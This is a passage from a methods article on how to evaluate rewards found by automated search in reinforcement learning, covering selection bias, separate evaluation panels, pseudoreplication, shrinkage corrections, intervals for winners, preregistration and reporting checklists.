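The middle panel improves the choice, raising the winner's average real lead from 0.053 to about 0.063. Its best score is biased again, as with Metoyer's finalists, but less than the search score is, because fewer rewards compete and each mean covers more runs. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a bound on this kind of bias in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, which studies automated judges that score a language model's answers. If the errors average zero and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve with variance v, the best of K scores overstates its true value by at most √(2v ln K) on average. With v = σ²/n, the bound is 0.158 for the search panel and 0.070 for the choice panel, whatever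 the true values are.

The final mean is unbiased only if no decision depends on it. If the designer dislikes the result and goes back to the runner-up, the final panel has become another selection panel, and the designer needs a fourth panel to get an unbiased mean. A designer with little compute can skip the middle panel and take the search winner straight to the final runs.

Researchers who tune algorithms learned earlier to use separate seeds for tuning and testing. The 2017 paper *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* describes tuning a logic-problem solver on a single problem, so only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. With one seed per evaluation, the tuner quickly reached the best score on its own seed, but the result did not carry over to 1,000 other seeds.

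Patterson and colleagues recommend selecting a setting, rerunning it on new seeds, usually many more than before, and reporting only the average from the new runs. They consider this a reasonable start and much better than tuning by hand. They also propose a way to show how uncertain the selection was. The researcher resamples each setting's runs with replacement, keeping the number of runs the same, and averages them. The researcher then records the highest of these averages and repeats the whole process many times.

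That procedure shows how much the winning score could vary, but the average winning score it produces is still too high. With sixteen equally good rewards and ten runs each, the ordinary winning score overstates the true value by 0.084. Redrawing the runs adds more noise before each maximum is taken, so the recorded maxima average about 0.115 too high. A simple fix is to score each round's winner only on the runs left out of that round's draw, about a third of them.

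### The same treatment for the comparison reward

Most reports compare the chosen reward with another one, such as a human-written reward or the incumbent. If either reward keeps the score that got it selected while the other gets fresh runs, the comparison favours the one that kept its score. Both rewards need the same number of fresh runs and the same rule for picking a checkpoint. Taking the best of ten checkpoints favours the reward with the more erratic training curve.

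The two rewards being compared also need equal tuning. Patterson and colleagues show how a comparison without it can mislead. In a simulated spacecraft landing task, a newly written deep Q-learning agent looked better than a freely available version of the same algorithm whose settings came from another task. Retuning the freely available version for the landing task greatly improved it. In a reward comparison, the learning rate and other settings may likewise suit one reward better than the other. The designer can tune them for each reward with the same number of trials, or leave them unchanged for both and state which reward they were meant for.

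Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison of two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on the running robot HalfCheetah. The original paper used five runs. With 30 runs, they got a lower average for SAC and more variation. Adding an initial phase of random exploration, which was in the published code but not in the paper, brought the average in line with the published one. Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds brought the variation closer too. This doesn't prove that the original researchers selected seeds, since five runs often show a narrow range by chance, but it shows why the seed should not be tuned. When Patterson and colleagues tuned DDPG as well, it was competitive with SAC, and probably better when neither had the exploration phase.

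### What counts as one observation

Suppose a researcher runs one search, retrains the winner 50 times and reports a narrow interval around the mean. The interval is valid for that reward but not for the search method, because another search with the same method would find a different reward.

In the robot-arm example, with sixteen candidates and five runs each, the true value of the winner has a standard deviation of about 0.043 from one search to the next. The table shows what this does to a 95% interval for the method's average result:

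| Searches | Fresh runs per winner | Interval if every run counts as independent | Interval that allows for differences between searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | ±0.04 | ±0.09 |
| 1 | 1,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.09 |
| 10 | 5 | ±0.04 | ±0.05 |

A researcher learns little more about the method by going from 50 retraining runs to 1,000, but the wrong interval becomes much narrower. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher runs one search with each and retrains each winner 50 times. The difference will be significant in an ordinary test 39% of the time. With 1,000 runs per winner, this rises to 83%. The last column also uses the figure 0.043, which nobody can estimate from a single search.

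Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines it as counting dependent observations as independent ones, and warns that it can make intervals wrong by more than a factor of ten. The remedy is to count repetitions at the level where the experiment draws new conditions. Metoyer treats the final comparison as one between two selected rewards, because one search with each method is not enough to rank CMA-ES against random search.

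*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an example from language models, which researchers pretrain on general text and then fine-tune for a task. Both stages depend on a random seed. In 125 runs, five fine-tunings of each of 25 pretrained models, the pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance on two tasks and 13% on a third. At 38%, treating all 125 runs as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.6. In general, one repetition must include every random stage that the compared methods go through. For a reward search, that means proposing new candidates, training on them and choosing again.

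Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, draw the same distinction for searches over instructions to a language model. They separate which candidate looked best in the completed search from how well the returned candidate would do on average if the whole search were run again. Repeating the search takes a lot of computation, so their method, SIREN, evaluates only the choice among candidates on a fixed shortlist. It repeatedly splits new test questions into two parts, weights the candidates by their scores on one part and evaluates them on the other. A designer could do something similar with the fresh runs of a few finalists. The result would measure how well the rule for choosing among those finalists performs, but would not include the uncertainty about which finalists another search would have found.

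### What to vary besides the seed

The conditions that should change between repetitions depend on what the designer wants to claim:

| Claim | What to redraw |
|---|---|
| This trained policy succeeds 80% of the time | Test episodes |
| Training with this reward gives 55% on average | Training seeds and test episodes |
| This reward also works with other algorithms | Algorithms and their settings, as well as seeds |
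| This reward helps on new tasks | Tasks that the search never used, as well as seeds |
| This search method finds good rewards | Whole searches |

A reward that does well with three algorithms and ten seeds each has been tested in 30 runs, but by the same counting rule those runs give only three observations of whether it works across algorithms. More seeds would make the three averages more precise but wouldn't show how the reward would do with a fourth algorithm, and Booth and colleagues' experiments give good reason to expect surprises.

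*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of tasks. It simulated 10,000 studies that each chose algorithm settings on two environments, drawn at random from six, and then tested them on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied widely between studies even when each used 100 seeds to choose the settings, and more widely still with three. Choosing settings on four of the six environments did not save any compute overall, because the studies then needed so many seeds. Someone who claims that a reward is general is therefore likely to learn more by testing it on another task than by running more seeds on the old ones.

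### Shrinking the score when retraining is too expensive

When a single run takes weeks, the designer may have to correct the search score by calculation. The simplest correction multiplies the winner's lead over the batch average by the real share, then adds the result to that average. In the robot-arm example, this lowers the single-run winner's score from 0.78 to about 0.53. With five runs per reward, the real share is 36%, so a winner at 0.65 in a batch that averages 0.50 is corrected to about 0.55.

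If the designer knew s and σ exactly and the normal model held, the corrected value after the five-run search would typically be off by 0.04, slightly better than the mean of ten fresh runs, whose standard error is 0.047. But the designer has to estimate s by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the sixteen means, and sixteen are too few for a good estimate. In 95% of such searches, the estimated real share would lie between 0 and 65%, which puts the corrected value of the same winner between 0.50 and 0.60. About one search in six would give an estimate of zero, as if all sixteen rewards were equally good. A search with only one run per reward gives no estimate.

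Hu and Tang found the same pattern when they tested shrinkage on rewritten instructions. With 16 test questions, the winners' measured advantages were on average 5.0 percentage points too high. Shrinking them brought the average within 0.6 points of the result on unused questions. But any one run gave an imprecise estimate of the share of the measured advantage that was real, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so shrinkage is more reliable on average over many searches than for a single search.

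The rewards in the batch also have to be similar enough to treat as one group. Take the earlier case in which twelve of sixteen rewards always fail, four have true values around 0.60, and the winner scores 0.76 in a single run. Shrinking the winner's score towards the average of all sixteen, using their average noise, gives 0.71, because the failures greatly increase the estimated spread of true values. Excluding the failures and shrinking towards the average of the four working rewards gives 0.62, which is close to the true value.

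### Intervals for a winner

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) makes no assumptions about how the true values are distributed. Its conditional method treats the winner's score as a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score would not have won. The estimate is the true value that would put the observed score at the median of this cut-off distribution. The ends of the 95% interval are the true values that would put the observed score at its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

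Suppose the winner of the five-run search averages 0.65. The width of the interval depends on how close the runner-up came:

| Method | Runner-up at 0.62 | Runner-up at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, ignoring selection | 0.52 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.09 to 0.77 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Hybrid | 0.41 to 0.77 | 0.50 to 0.78 |

The correction changes almost nothing when the winner is well ahead, but when the runner-up is close, the conditional estimate falls to 0.57 and its interval becomes nearly useless. This happens because a score just above the cut-off is compatible with a wide range of low true values. Small gaps are normal in this example, where the top two of sixteen rewards are on average 0.04 apart.

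The hybrid method limits how wide the interval can get. It first calculates an interval wide enough to cover all sixteen true values at once with 99.5% probability, then applies the conditional method within it. The guarantee is weaker than the conditional method's, because hybrid intervals contain the winner's true value 95% of the time on average over all the rewards that might win, rather than for each possible winner separately.

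Statisticians disagree about which guarantee matters. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid by default. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, prefer the conditional guarantee and support it with a simulation in which one candidate is truly best. Their 90% intervals, widened to allow for the number of candidates, contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. Such intervals are therefore most likely to mislead someone about a reward's value when they have chosen the wrong reward. Fresh runs largely remove the need to choose between these guarantees, because they give an interval that is valid whichever reward won. Ten fresh runs give about ±0.11, which is narrower than the hybrid interval when the top candidates are close.

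Both methods assume roughly normal scores, a known or well-estimated noise level, and a fixed list of candidates from which the highest score wins. Five-run averages of success rates that pile up near 0 and 1 fit these assumptions poorly. The assumptions also fit poorly when a language model writes each round's rewards in response to the last round's scores, because luck then affects which candidates exist. Corrections of this kind cannot recover a better reward that the search discarded, or show that the winner works with only one algorithm.

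The methods can still help to explain a disappointing retraining. Andrews and colleagues apply them to a US trial of job training at 13 sites, where one site raised earnings by more than $6,500 but a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites failed. The original site's lead was so clear that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3. Luck in picking the best site could not explain the failure, so the programme must have worked differently elsewhere. If a reward with an equally clear lead does far worse on fresh seeds, the designer should look for a difference in software, settings or hardware before attributing the drop to the winner's curse.

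### When a correction is worth its variance

Correcting the winner's score removes bias but usually makes the estimate noisier. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compare the available methods in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total. When the options differed by half a standard deviation of a single observation or less, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate. Cross-fitting chooses the winner on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. When the options differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected score did best on every criterion. In a simulation based on a commercial testing platform, where most changes had no effect, shrinkage gave the smallest average squared error.

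In the robot-arm example, the true values of the rewards have a spread of only a third of σ, and each reward has five runs, fewer than any option in those simulations. The example is therefore well within the range of conditions where correction helps. Correction is unnecessary when a search compares a working reward with obvious failures. Berman and colleagues also warn that a noisier estimate can hide a real improvement over an established option, so a designer who must show that a new reward beats the current one may benefit more from extra runs than from any correction formula.

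In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a controlled amount of randomness to the selection. They report shorter intervals than existing methods give, and choices nearly as good as taking the top scorers.

### Public plans and worn-out panels

The three panels protect a result only if the designer keeps to them. Preregistration means publishing the plan, including the number of finalists, the rule for choosing between them and the final comparisons, before the results exist. It prevents the designer from extending the shortlist after a panel gives bad results or changing the task metric until the new reward wins. Metoyer registered the final tests even earlier, before the search had produced any scores.

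A public list of seeds lets readers check that the panels do not overlap. *Across-Design Uncertainty in Short Pricing Panels* (2026), an economics paper, lists seeds 20,000 to 24,000 for choosing among methods, 30,000 to 34,000 for checking the registered rules, and other ranges for the published results. Readers can also use such a list to spot missing runs. Patterson and colleagues advise against dropping or replacing runs in which training broke down, since the reward itself may tend to cause breakdowns. Readers cannot tell from a plan or a list whether a team made private trial runs beforehand.

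A final panel's scores become biased when they influence later decisions. Suppose a team tests a reward on ten reserved seeds, revises it, tests it on the same seeds again, and repeats this until it publishes the best of ten versions. If the versions are equally good, the published score is about 0.07 too high. Hu and Tang measured this kind of bias in loops that reused one set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the current version's score was inflated by 13.6 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1.7 points when it had 256. Testing the first and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

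Seeds are easier to replace than test material, because a designer can pick new numbers and do more runs. Held-out tasks, hand-built layouts and recorded data are scarce, so a team should save them for claims that depend on them. Reusing them does not always do serious harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports significant overfitting on every benchmark, but the gain was mild compared with the effect of splitting the data differently, and tuning without the test set often chose the same setting. The paper encourages researchers to disclose such tuning. That is good advice for rewards too, but a panel of ten training runs is noisy enough for selection to matter much more.

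### Is retraining worth the compute?

Ten final runs add 12.5% to an 80-run search, or 25% if the comparison reward also needs ten. If the total must stay at 80 runs, the designer can test fourteen rewards five times each instead of sixteen and use the ten runs saved for the final evaluation. This lowers the winner's average real lead from 0.053 to 0.051, but the designer avoids publishing a score that is 0.095 too high.

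A two-stage design leaves the search runs out of the final score, but it doesn't waste them, because they identify the reward. Splitting the existing runs into one half for choosing and another for scoring would be more wasteful. In simulations based on the job-training trial, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing with half the data lowered the true benefit of the chosen site by more than a quarter. When even ten fresh runs are too many, one still gives an unbiased score, but its standard deviation is 0.15, so it is best combined with a shrunken search score.

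A more serious objection is that a designer only needs the right ranking. Berman and colleagues point out that the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option the designer picks, not on its estimate. If the rewards' estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't help a designer who must use one of the sixteen rewards.

Few designers are in that position. Suppose a human-written reward has a well-established true value of 0.60, and the search winner scores 0.65 but has a true value of 0.55. Even if the winner is the best of the sixteen, switching to it would lower the true value by 0.05. Designers also use the score to decide whether to continue the search and whether the reward is good enough for a real robot, and other researchers use it to compare the reward with results from a different batch.

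### What to report

A reader who wants to use or compare a searched reward needs:

- the reward's code, the task metric, the learning context, the length of training and the checkpoint rule;
- the number of candidates, runs per candidate and complete searches, including any that the researchers left out of the results;
- the seeds in each panel, the rule for choosing the winner, and any earlier use of the final panel;
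- the search score and re-evaluated score of every finalist, side by side;
- the result of every final run, with the mean, an interval, and a statement of whether the interval describes a policy, a reward or a search method;
- the same information for the comparison reward, including how much tuning it received;
- any algorithms, settings or tasks outside the search on which the researchers tested the reward, including those where it failed.
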